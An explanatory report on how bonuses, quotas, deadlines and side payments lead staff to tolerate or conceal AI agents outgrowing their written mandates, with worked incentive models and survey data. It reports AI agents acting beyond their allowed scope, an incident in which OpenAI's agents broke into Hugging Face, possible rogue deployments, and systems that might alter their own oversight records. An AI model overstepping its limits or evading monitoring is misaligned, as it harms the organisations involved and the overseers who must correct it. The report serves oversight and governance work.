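# How Profit, Quotas and Side Payments Lead People to Tolerate or Hide an AI System's Growth, and How to Get It Reported

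## What growth beyond a mandate is, and who is placed to see it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It can run code, search a database, place an order or send a message without a person typing each command. Companies now run many of these agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at any one time in August 2026.

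An AI system can outgrow the limits its organisation sets. Staff may cause this by starting extra copies or lending it a password, or the system may find a way around a restriction. The people who work with the system every day are the most likely to notice, but they may have reason to keep quiet if the extra capacity helps them finish their work, meet a target or earn a larger bonus.

### The mandate and the ways past it

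A mandate is the written set of limits on what an AI system may do, use, spend and decide, and the name of a person who may change them. Growth beyond the mandate is any increase in the system's copies, computing power, permissions, spending or decisions that exceeds those limits without approval.

An imaginary wholesaler uses AI agents to reorder stock. The mandate allows four copies of the system on one rented server. They may read the stock records and the suppliers' price lists, spend up to £5,000 a day, and choose quantities but not suppliers. Only the head of purchasing may change any of this. In December a supervisor starts six more copies for the Christmas rush and leaves them running. Someone moves the system to a server with four times the computing power because the overnight price comparison was slow. An engineer lends it a login to the payment system to clear one stuck invoice,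 and nobody withdraws the login. Daily orders gradually rise to £9,000 because the software applies the limit to each order instead of the day's total. The system used to suggest new suppliers for a buyer to approve, but the buyer grew tired of approving them and switched that step off, so orders now go to new suppliers directly.

The definition depends on whether the growth was approved, not on its size. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's own account that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. That rise is growth beyond a mandate only if nobody entitled to approve it did so.

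Much of this growth has no clear starting point. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, with further training on company data, new tool connections and new workflows. By March its abilities may differ substantially, though each change looked immaterial. One assessed system can also split into several variants that then change separately. Someone who watches this happen may never see a change that looks like a breach, and without a written limit they can report little more than an impression.

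The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, uses a narrower term, "rogue deployment", for a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the AI agents inside the four companies it studied plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not the means to make them highly robust. Growth beyond the mandate includes rogue deployments and also the more ordinary case in which somebody knows about the growth.

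### The path of a warning

A warning about a system usually starts near the machine and has to reach people with more authority. Logs and automated alerts come first, and they can cover nearly everything the system does, but they stop only what someone has programmed them to stop. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published after the company's AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, describes monitoring software that checks the models' written reasoning and tool use for signs such as deception, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the software detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

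The operator, who runs the system day to day, sees its actual work and often notices things that no alert covers, such as an approval step that has gone missing. How much an operator can stop depends on their access rights. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that human reviewers have authority to stop an AI agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, roll back actions that have not yet taken effect, or force a return to manual work.

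A line manager can usually halt a project or reassign its staff, but sees the system mainly through its output, costs, deadlines and whatever the operator mentions. A checker is a person or body whose job is to verify that a system stays within its mandate. Checkers may compare logs from many teams, which an operator cannot do. Their power to stop a system or project varies. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

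Executives can stop almost anything, and they decide largely from documents. Two common ones are the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe to use, and the system card, a developer's account of a model and its tests. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that these documents once showed that somebody understood the system but may no longer do so, because decisions are made under growing time pressure and AI-generated text can look coherent even when nobody understands what it describes. They base this warning on reasoning about an invented robotics company and a published argument about AI risk, and did not measure what executives know.

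The board sees still less of the daily record, but it can question executives, commission an inquiry, order a pause or replace the people in charge. At OpenAI, the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practice. Regulators, outside evaluators, courts and the press mostly see what the company sends them. Some can compel disclosure or impose penalties, usually long after the first alert.

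So the people who see the most of a system tend to have the least power to stop it, and a warning may pass through several people, any of whom can drop it, before it reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI's new rules reduce the number of handovers. Paged staff may end an experiment themselves, and if the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

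Someone needs to be responsible for the stop decision, which is the decision to pause or shut down a system while a warning is investigated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises naming that person or role before an AI system starts work, because if no one is responsible for an escalation, no one is accountable for its outcome. OpenAI had a response plan and several oversight bodies before July 2026, but according to its report, it is still clarifying who has the authority to make decisions in such incidents.

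### Why human witnesses matter when software does the watching

Software now does most of the monitoring of AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues combined two of Anthropic's disclosures: its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of those (one in 2,000), after software has filtered and summarised them. The monitors flag only one or two in every thousand transcripts, so people read at most about one transcript in a million.

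Human witnesses still matter, because an alert has no effect until a person responds to it or a rule that a person wrote triggers a response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that on 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, responders traced it to AI agents, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. People also choose what the software monitors. OpenAI acknowledges that it had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning more on internal coding work than on research workloads.

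Because so few transcripts reach a reader, whoever sets the filter strongly influences what the organisation learns. A manager who raises the filter's threshold may be sensibly reducing false alarms or may be protecting a profitable system, and the setting looks the same either way.

A fully automatic stop would depend less on anyone's willingness to speak. OpenAI is working on one for evaluations in which the paged staff don't respond. But someone would still decide which systems the rule covers and who may override it. The logs are also incomplete. They may show that the wholesaler's buyer switched off the approval step, but probably not that a supervisor had told the buyer in the corridor that nobody would mind.

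### Systems that only insiders use

Once a product is on the market, many people with no obligation to its maker can observe it. Users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper point out that a system used only internally produces none of these signals.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an early account of this problem, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only to the organisation that develops it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and finished its Voice Engine in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. A company may give access to all staff, to selected teams, or to a handful of leaders, and the fewer people have access, the fewer possible witnesses there are. The paper also considers a system used only by other AI systems,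 which would leave no human user to notice anything.

Stix and colleagues are also concerned about what such a system may be able to do. It might read the company's code, use large amounts of computing power, write the code that trains its successors, and put that code into operation. It might even be allowed to change its own oversight mechanisms, and could then damage the records that would reveal growth in its permissions. When they wrote, no outside body oversaw the granting of such permissions. They had little public evidence about actual practice and call this part of their analysis speculative. By late 2026 companies were publishing figures on internal use, but Pistillo and colleagues complain that publication was voluntary and sporadic, and that each company used its own measures.

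The law fills only part of the gap. Kwon and Casper compared the main rules in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Regulators don't receive the underlying test data and can't independently verify the summaries. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if people face imminent danger. For systems used only internally, European Union regulators receive mainly a high-level description of safety processes, plus reports of serious incidents. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong and cover little of the months of ordinary operation before it. Kwon and Casper conclude that, under a proposed federal law, a company could run a highly capable internal system for years without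 detection unless a whistleblower spoke up or the company released it.

Outside evaluators can see more than regulators do, on terms the company accepts. For its 2026 report, METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw written reasoning. Each company could redact its private information, and could withdraw silently before approving the release of that information. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good working relationships influenced such judgements.

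An investigation of a serious incident would need deeper access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives METR's list: running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, searching the training data and interviewing staff. Interviews help only if staff are willing to say what they saw.

Companies other than AI developers also have few outsiders who can see a system's growth. The wholesaler's suppliers see its orders, but not the extra copies, the bigger server or the borrowed login.

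### Not noticing, tolerating, helping and concealing

When growth is discovered late, people tend to ask who "let it happen". That phrase covers four different states a witness could have been in, and they call for different responses.

| State | What the person did | Evidence that points to it | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | Did not know of the growth | Unopened alerts, reviews lasting seconds, a written reason for judging an alert false | Fewer cases per reviewer, clearer limits, better tools |
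| Tolerating | Noticed the growth and let it continue without reporting it | Messages showing that the person understood, with no report afterwards | What silence pays, and what a report costs |
| Helping | Knowingly made the growth possible or larger | Approvals, logins or budget transfers in the person's name | Removal of the power to approve alone |
| Concealing | Acted so that others would not learn of it | Deleted records, relabelled costs, pressure on colleagues to stay quiet | Records the person cannot alter, and a formal inquiry |

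Complicity means knowing of the growth and tolerating or concealing it. Knowingly helping the growth without reporting it counts as tolerating it. A person who failed to notice the growth is not complicit, however serious the consequences. The engineer who lent the payment login belongs in the table's first row if nobody had shown her the mandate. So does a responder who reads an alert and honestly believes it is a false alarm.

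Not noticing and tolerating are the hardest to tell apart, because the visible result of both is that no report arrives. Records of the reviewer's own behaviour help. For example, a reviewer who approves 200 requests an hour has probably noticed very little. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests tracking how long reviewers spend on a case, how many approvals they give per hour and how often they escalate, and setting a maximum load for each reviewer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds a measure of how often people approve something without opening the available evidence.

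An organisation can get stronger evidence by planting harmless breaches of the mandate and checking whether staff report them. Suppose a reviewer reports nine out of ten planted breaches but none of the real ones, which sped up her own team's work. If the planted breaches were no easier to spot and she could not tell they were tests, she probably noticed at least some of the real ones and did not report them.

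Deliberate ignorance does not fit neatly into any one row of the table. A manager who suspects growth and avoids looking does not, strictly, know of it. But if he tells his staff to stop sending him alerts, he is engaging in concealment, because he is discouraging reports. A side payment can also be a motive. It is anything of value that a checker or witness receives outside the official pay scheme in return for silence or leniency. Such a payment is good evidence that the recipient knew there was something to be silent about.

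Mistaking the reason for a lapse leads to the wrong remedy. Training won't help if a buyer already understood the limit, and punishing an overloaded reviewer for missing an alert gives the next reviewer a reason to hide mistakes.

### What a gain to the witness can change

Two quantities turn this into something an organisation can estimate. The reporting rate is the share of noticed cases of growth beyond the mandate that witnesses pass to someone able to stop them. The detection probability is the chance that a given case reaches such a person. Where the warning depends on a human witness, the two are linked:

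detection probability = chance that a witness notices × reporting rate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that witnesses notice 80% of cases and report 90% of those. The detection probability is then 72%. If the growth brings them a bonus and they report only 30% of the cases they notice, the probability drops to 24%, even though the software, alerts and staff are the same. Personal gain may also reduce the share of cases they notice, since people look less hard for what they would rather not find. If that share falls to 60%, the detection probability drops to 18%.

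Anyone who relies on real witnesses mainly needs to know how far they move along that scale when they profit from a system's growth.

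## Stating the mandate and measuring growth against it

A witness who profits from a system's growth can easily excuse not reporting it if nobody wrote down how large the system was meant to be. A supervisor can say that the extra copies seemed normal, and a reviewer can say that she never knew the limit. A mandate that states the limit removes both excuses, because anyone can compare it with the system's current size.

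An imaginary retail chain uses a fleet of AI agents to buy its stock. The fleet's mandate allows 100 copies. Store managers keep asking for faster orders, the operations team keeps starting extra copies, and the fleet grows by 4% a week.

### What to write down

The table shows a possible mandate for this fleet, with made-up figures, and the excuse that each entry takes away.

| Entry | For the purchasing fleet | Excuse it removes |
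|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every copy, including test, paused and temporary ones, each with its own login | "Those copies don't count" |
| Copies | 100 at any moment | "It was only a few more" |
| Computing power | 20 servers of a named type | "We added no copies, just faster machines" |
| Permissions | Read stock records and price lists, and place orders; nothing else | "Nobody said it couldn't" |
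| Spending | £400,000 a day for all copies together | "Each order was under the limit" |
| Decisions | Quantities only; a buyer approves every contact with a new supplier | "It only asked for a quote" |
| Owner | The head of purchasing, by name | "I thought another team ran it" |
| Who may raise a limit | The financial controller, by name and in writing | "My manager said it was fine" |
| Expiry | 31 March, when the fleet stops unless the controller renews the mandate | "It was temporary" |

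Each limit needs a unit as well as a number. The wholesaler's limit of £5,000 a day failed because the software applied it to each order. Decisions are harder to put a number on, so the entry has to specify where the system's authority ends. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing AI agent that should only suggest vendors but emails one of them for a quote. A spending limit would not catch this because no money moves.

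The owner and the person who may raise a limit should be different people. The wholesaler let its head of purchasing change every limit, even though a bigger system would make her department look more productive. Only someone who does not gain from the growth should have that power, which rules out anyone whose bonus rises with the fleet's output. The retail chain's controller qualifies only if her targets don't depend on that output.

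With an expiry date, the December copies stop by default instead of running until somebody removes them. Anyone who wants to keep them has to ask, and the request leaves a record.

Software can enforce some of these entries directly, for example by refusing to start copy number 101. Someone can still change a limit, so the controller should receive notice of every change.

### The moving baseline

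Even a precise limit does little good if reviewers measure growth from the wrong starting point. If the fleet starts at 100 copies and grows 4% a week, it adds only four copies in the first week, but it passes 110 in week 3 and reaches 160 in week 12.

Suppose the operations manager reviews the fleet every four weeks. An alarm sounds if the fleet is more than 20% above its baseline, and each review resets the baseline to the current size. At 4% a week, the fleet grows by about 17% between reviews (1.04⁴ ≈ 1.17), so the alarm never sounds. After a year of 13 such periods, the fleet is about 7.7 times its original size (1.17¹³ ≈ 7.7).

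| Week | Copies | Moving alarm: 20% above the last review | Fixed alarm: 20% above the approved 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 117 | 120: silent | 120: silent |
| 8 | 137 | 140: silent | 120: sounding since week 5 |
| 12 | 160 | 164: silent | 120: sounding |
| 24 | 256 | 263: silent | 120: sounding |
| 52 | 769 | 788: silent | 120: sounding |

In general, steady growth escapes a moving alarm whenever

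(1 + g)ᵏ < 1 + a

where g is the weekly growth rate, k is the number of weeks between reviews and a is the alarm's margin. With four-week reviews and a 20% margin, anything below about 4.7% a week escapes, which allows nearly elevenfold growth in a year. More frequent reviews make the problem worse if each one resets the baseline. With weekly resets, the fleet could grow by 19% every week in silence.

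This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A manager may compare this month's report with last month's, and monitoring software that learns what is normal from recent weeks makes a similar comparison. But a moving baseline is also convenient for anyone who would rather not mention the growth. By the end of the year, the operations manager has 13 reviews on file, each truthfully recording growth within the permitted margin.

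*Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Department of Defense gave a weapons programme a new baseline of cost goals when the old goals became unachievable, then measured cost growth from the new baseline. The department told Congress that the unit cost of the F/A-22 fighter had fallen by 0.33% in the four months since the latest reset. It did not report that the cost had risen by 72% over 143 months, after adjusting for inflation. The F/A-22 programme had reset its baseline 14 times, and 49 of the 81 programmes in the department's 2003 reports had done so more than once. GAO accepted that a new baseline can serve a legitimate purpose, and the department was not breaking the law, which did not require it to tell Congress when it reset one.

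Congress responded by keeping both baselines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, the department must notify Congress when unit cost rises 15% above the current baseline or 30% above the original one. The breach becomes "critical" at 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original. Since 2009, the law has presumed that a programme in critical breach will end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies in writing that it should continue. The department can revise the original baseline only after a critical breach. When Congress added the original baseline to the test, 11 more programmes were in breach.

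The retail chain can copy this arrangement. If the controller raises the limit to 130 for a good reason, the alarm for the current limit moves to 130 too. But every report still gives the fleet's size as a multiple of the original 100, so a long series of small, reasonable increases remains visible.

People can still game the count when there are two baselines. GAO found that the cost of each Comanche helicopter rose by about 62% in 27 months. The department stayed below the 25% threshold by excluding the increase that came from restructuring the programme and ordering fewer aircraft. The fleet's managers could do the same by leaving "temporary" copies out of the total. They could also keep the number at 100 and move every copy to a more powerful server. The mandate therefore includes every copy in the count and sets a separate limit on computing power.

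### How often companies report out-of-scope AI agents

Surveys published in 2026 suggest that AI agents often go beyond what their companies intended. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating AI agents. According to TechInformed, 65% reported that an AI agent had acted outside its "intended scope or authorized access", with 29% reporting a measurable impact and 36% a near miss. Both figures are shares of all respondents, although some trade coverage, such as IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*, gives the 29% as a share of the 65%. Just over a third of respondents knew of no such action, and 1% were unsure.

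The nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance found similar results when it surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. In its report, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 53% said that AI agents exceeded their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and only 8% said this never happened. The chief executive of Zenity, which sponsored the survey, called such violations routine for nine in ten organisations, a figure that seems to include everyone who did not answer "never".

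Both sponsors sell products that address the problem. Cequence Security, which sells security software for AI agents, commissioned EMA's survey. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) discloses that Zenity paid for its survey and helped write the questions, although the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. Sponsorship is a reason to be careful with broad questions, where a single minor lapse counts as a "yes", though it doesn't make the answers false.

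Respondents can report only what their organisation noticed, so a company that answers "never" may have well-controlled AI agents or poor monitoring. Self-reports can also overcount. If nobody wrote down an agent's scope, the respondent has to decide afterwards what it was, and may count behaviour that another company would consider normal.

The surveys also count organisations rather than incidents. A company is part of the 65% whether it had one unwanted email or a year of unapproved spending, and EMA's report does not break down the impacts by severity. The questions also don't match growth beyond the mandate very closely. An out-of-scope action may happen once and leave the system no larger, while the figures might miss a supervisor who starts 60 extra copies that all do their normal work. The headline results support the view that a large company should expect its AI agents to cross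 limits, but they don't show whether any staff knew and kept quiet, so they give no estimate of how often people tolerate it.

### Confidence and practice

The same surveys are more informative when they compare what respondents believe with what they say they do. A sponsor might prefer alarming answers but has no obvious reason to want respondents to sound confident.

| Survey | What respondents believed or claimed | What they reported in practice |
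|---|---|---|
| EMA | 94% were very or somewhat confident that their AI agents had no more access than they needed | 33% gave new AI agents only the access their task required |
| EMA | 92% were confident that their governance could keep pace with change | 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one AI agent's actions over the past 30 days |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 68% were highly confident that they could see their AI agents | 82% had discovered previously unknown ones in the past year |
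| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 66% had clear limits on what AI agents may do | 11% automatically blocked an action that exceeded them |

The January figures come from Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which surveyed 418 IT and security staff. Token Security, another vendor, paid for the survey.

The first row implies that at least 61% of EMA's respondents were confident without restricting access to the task. A few may have been right, since some jobs need broad access. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) breaks down the respondents who did not restrict access: 38% gave broad access and reviewed it periodically, 8% gave broad access and rarely or never reviewed it, nearly 11% gave an AI agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, and almost 9% had no consistent process. EMA argues that permissions drift from what each task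 needs and that this drift causes the out-of-scope actions. That is plausible, but finding both in the same sample does not show that one causes the other.

Missing records matter more for complicity. If the retail chain's controller asks in week 12 who started the last 60 copies, an incomplete log lets everyone blame someone else. A log that records a copy's actions under a supervisor's login is little better. More than two-thirds of organisations cannot clearly tell an AI agent's actions from a person's, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026).

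Many companies would also struggle to fill in the other entries of the mandate. In EMA's survey, 47% had no automated, central inventory of their AI agents. Only 15% of respondents to the Zenity survey said that more than three-quarters of their AI agents had a defined owner, and only 21% in the Token survey had a formal process for retiring agents. The people who approve agents are often responsible for delivering technology. SecureWorld reports that chief information or technology officers approved the use of AI agents at 54.5% of organisations, and security chiefs at 15.8%. Whether the information and technology officers gained from approving more agents would depend on their targets.

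### Do tight limits block useful work?

The retail chain's operations team could fairly object that the extra copies did useful work. Shops needed stock, and a fleet limited to 100 copies would have delivered it late. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, warns that putting the same controls on every AI agent over-restricts the simple ones, which slows delivery and leads staff to build their own agents outside official channels. For the retail chain, that would be worse than a loose limit, because the unofficial copies wouldn't appear in any inventory. In EMA's survey, 67.8% of respondents had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment, though the figure doesn't separate needless delays from well-founded ones.

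One answer is to match the controls to the risk. Gartner suggests light checks for AI agents that can only read data and the strictest checks for agents that act without asking, including automatic halts when an agent crosses a threshold. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, cybersecurity agencies from five countries likewise advise companies to start with lower-risk tasks and expand from there.

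The other answer is to make approval quick and record it. The controller, or a named deputy, could promise a decision within one working day. Each request would include the new number, the reason and an end date, after which the old limit returns. She could approve predictable peaks in advance, such as 130 copies for December. She would approve limits rather than individual orders, because Gartner warns that people who must approve every action can become less careful when they are rushed or tired.

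This would be a small burden on the chain. If each approval raised the limit by 20%, the fleet could have grown to 769 copies with 12 approvals in the year. The growth would have been just as fast, but someone who did not gain from it would have approved every increase.

A controller who grants every request without thought would recreate the moving baseline, except that each reset would be signed. To guard against this, the chain could keep the original limit as a reference and require a more senior person to decide any request above 150 copies, with the full history of increases attached. At 4% growth a week, the third request would arrive in week 10 and ask for 173 copies, so it would go to the more senior person while the fleet was still below one and a half times its originally approved size.

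## Finding who gains: profit, deadlines and quotas

If the controller answers requests within a day, the operations manager can easily ask for approval for his extra copies. He may still prefer not to ask, because she might say no. The more he would lose from a refusal, the more tempted he will be to stay silent, and the same is true of everyone else who can see the fleet growing. A company can work out most of these potential losses in advance from documents it already has.

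### Listing what each witness gains

The company first lists the people who could notice the growth, which includes anyone who opens the fleet's dashboard, pays its bills, works with its output or reads a report on it. It then asks what would change for each of them if the unapproved copies stopped tomorrow. Most of the answers are in bonus plans, share grants, promotion criteria, team targets, project calendars and staff rotas.

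In week 12, the retail chain has 160 copies running, 60 more than its mandate allows. The chain belongs to an American group that pays bonuses in dollars. Its list might look like this.

| Person | What they can see | What the growth brings them | What a report could cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Number of copies and their output | A bonus of 5% of what the extra copies earn | The bonus, and questions about why he didn't ask |
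| Shift supervisor | Every copy she starts | A daily order target met | The target, and perhaps her job |
| Engineer | Servers and logins | Fewer complaints about slow orders; shares in the group | A weekend spent removing copies |
| Buyer | New suppliers | Fewer approvals to read | The approvals come back |
| Head of purchasing | Monthly totals | A stronger case for promotion | Proof that she lost track of a fleet she owns |
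| Store managers | Faster deliveries | Better sales figures | Emptier shelves |
| Software vendor | Copies it bills for | Higher fees | A smaller contract |
| Financial controller | Server bills | Nothing | Time, and a quarrel with purchasing |

A list that covered only bonuses would leave out the buyer, who gains free afternoons. She is also the person who would know that the fleet had begun to deal with new suppliers by itself. The controller gains nothing from silence, but she can't tell from a server bill who started a copy or why.

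Shares give many people a small gain. Suppose the extra copies add $1.44 million to the group's yearly profit, and investors value the group at 15 times its profit, or $500 million. If they expect the extra profit to last, the group's value rises by $21.6 million, or 4.3%. An engineer with $50,000 of shares gains about $2,160. That is unlikely to keep anyone quiet, but the gain could be far larger at an AI developer whose value depends on its next model.

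The list shows who has a reason to keep quiet, but not whether they did. It also covers only rewards from the company itself, so finding payments for silence requires a separate search.

### The price of the manager's silence

Each of the 60 unapproved copies earns the chain $2,000 a month, and the manager's bonus is 5% of those earnings. His yearly gain is therefore:

60 × $2,000 × 12 × 5% = $72,000

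Suppose he also faces a 10% chance each year that the chain finds out and fines him $20,000. His expected fine is 10% × $20,000 = $2,000 a year, so he is still $70,000 ahead if he stays silent.

Changing only one of these numbers does little to make silence unprofitable. With a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $720,000. Even certain discovery would not be enough if the penalty were $20,000 and he kept the bonus.

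His gain also grows with each extra copy. One is worth $1,200 a year to him, which is less than the $2,000 expected penalty, so he would do better to report it. Two are worth $2,400, so from the second copy on he gains more by staying silent. The fleet adds four copies in its first week, so it passes that point within days.

The $72,000 overstates what he risks by asking, because the controller might approve the copies and let him keep the bonus. If she would approve eight requests out of ten, asking costs him an expected 20% × $72,000 = $14,400, which is still seven times the expected penalty. This calculation measures only his financial incentive to stay silent. His conscience, his reputation or his dislike of risk could lead him to report anyway.

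### When the company pays for one duty and can't measure another

The bonus also changes how the manager spends his day. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (the "agent" is an employee), studied jobs with several duties, some easier to measure than others. In their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, and a factory worker on piece rates may produce more and take less care of the machine.

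In the manager's job, output is easy to measure. Attention to the fleet's limits is hard to measure, because a week without reports may mean that he checked carefully or that he didn't look. Let t₁ be the attention he gives to output and t₂ the attention he gives to the limits. The chain can observe only

x = t₁ + noise

and it pays him

pay = αx + β

where β is his salary and α is the bonus rate. The effort costs him C(t₁ + t₂). Because the cost depends on the total, an hour spent on one duty makes an hour on the other more tiring.

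An hour on the limits is as tiring as an hour on output, but only the hour on output earns him α. In the model, he therefore spends no time on the limits (t₂ = 0), however long he works and even if the bonus rate is small.

The manager still works without a bonus, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are content to work up to a certain point, say 40 hours a week, and need extra pay only beyond it. On a fixed salary, he works his 40 hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he follows the chain's instructions and spends 35 on output and five on the limits. A bonus might raise his total to 45 hours, but he would spend them all on output. Their Proposition 1 is that a fixed wage is the best contract of this kind if the unmeasured duty is essential, meaning that the job is worth nothing to the employer without it. This holds even for an employee who doesn't mind risk.

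These are strong assumptions. Few companies lose everything when an AI system exceeds a limit, and many employees care about limits without being paid to. Work on one duty may also help with the other. If employees can count copies during the same log review they use to find slow ones, rewarding output would encourage some counting too, and the case for a bonus would be stronger. The result is best read as a warning that an output bonus does more damage as the other duty becomes more important and harder to measure.

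Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from pay contracts and doesn't test whether bonuses make people overlook breaches. For example, fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while salaried managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive on sales or profit. The model can explain this difference, since a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value.

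A manager who is too busy to count copies has only failed to notice the growth, but a second version of the model comes closer to describing toleration. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), considers a performance measure that also counts something the employer doesn't want. At the retail chain, let e₁ be the extra output that the manager achieves within the mandate and e₂ the extra output from unapproved copies. The chain wants e₁ but pays him α(e₁ + e₂).

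As an illustration, suppose that the first kind of output costs him e₁²/2 in effort and the second costs him ke₂²/2, where k is small if starting copies is easy. He then chooses

e₁ = α and e₂ = α/k

If k is 1/4, e₂ is four times e₁, and 80% of the improvement the chain rewards comes from copies it never approved. Holmström notes that an employee may dislike manipulating the measure on moral grounds, which would raise k. With AI agents, k could be very low, because starting another copy may take only a few seconds.

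### Profit: Meta and scam advertising

A company can decide how much money a whole team's enforcement may cost it. In November 2025, Reuters described internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp (reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Late in 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It banned an advertiser only when its software rated fraud at least 95% likely, and it charged suspects below that threshold higher ad prices.

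According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager overseeing the effort wrote. Other documents contained a comparison much like the operations manager's. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, and it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the higher legal risk.

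Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate rough and said it included many legitimate ads, though he declined to give the corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months. Two US senators asked regulators to investigate, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication.

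The documents are good evidence that revenue influenced how much enforcement Meta's managers would allow, but they contain little about what any individual stood to gain. There was also a legitimate reason for some limit, because the allowance covered honest advertisers whom the team blocked by mistake, and a team with no limit might block too many of them.

Meta's staff also spoke up about ads from China, according to a second Reuters article, from December 2025, on the Pulitzer Prizes' page. Safety staff warned their leaders in April 2024 that harm was growing. A special team then cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue in half a year. A later document recorded that the team had to pause its work after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", meaning Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was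 always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. In either account, staff had reported the problem, and the people who decided how to respond also had to protect revenue.

A company could easily apply a revenue limit to AI agents. Suppose the retail chain takes in $400 million every six months and lets its controller stop copies only if the lost revenue stays within 0.15% of that, or $600,000. The 60 unapproved copies earn $720,000 in six months, or $12,000 each. She could stop 50 and would have to leave ten running, even though she had noticed all 60 and had nothing to gain from any of them.

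### Deadlines: the warnings at OpenAI

When a bonus depends on a deadline, the amount someone loses by reporting a problem depends on when they report it. Suppose the chain's engineer will receive $15,000 if a new version of the fleet goes live by 1 December, and investigating a warning takes a week. She loses nothing if she reports unapproved copies in October, but if she reports them on 28 November, she and everyone else on the project each lose $15,000. The incentive list therefore needs a column for deadlines, and someone has to update the list as those dates approach.

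The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (29 September 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. They were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols in response. Two employees also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly.

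Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took every security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development. The newspaper saw messages from the employees, whom it doesn't name, and discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

If the account is right, the executives themselves gave the schedule as their reason, which is more direct evidence of motive than most such cases offer. It doesn't show what any of them would have lost personally from a delay. The New York Times doesn't report whether their bonuses or shares depended on the schedule, and they may have believed the existing monitoring was good enough. It is also unclear whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the attack.

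Both employees spoke up, so neither tolerated anything. The executives' reply didn't necessarily make them complicit either, because they had heard that monitoring was weak, not that a system had outgrown its mandate. But weak monitoring makes such growth harder to notice, so a deadline can lower the chance of detection even before there is anything to report.

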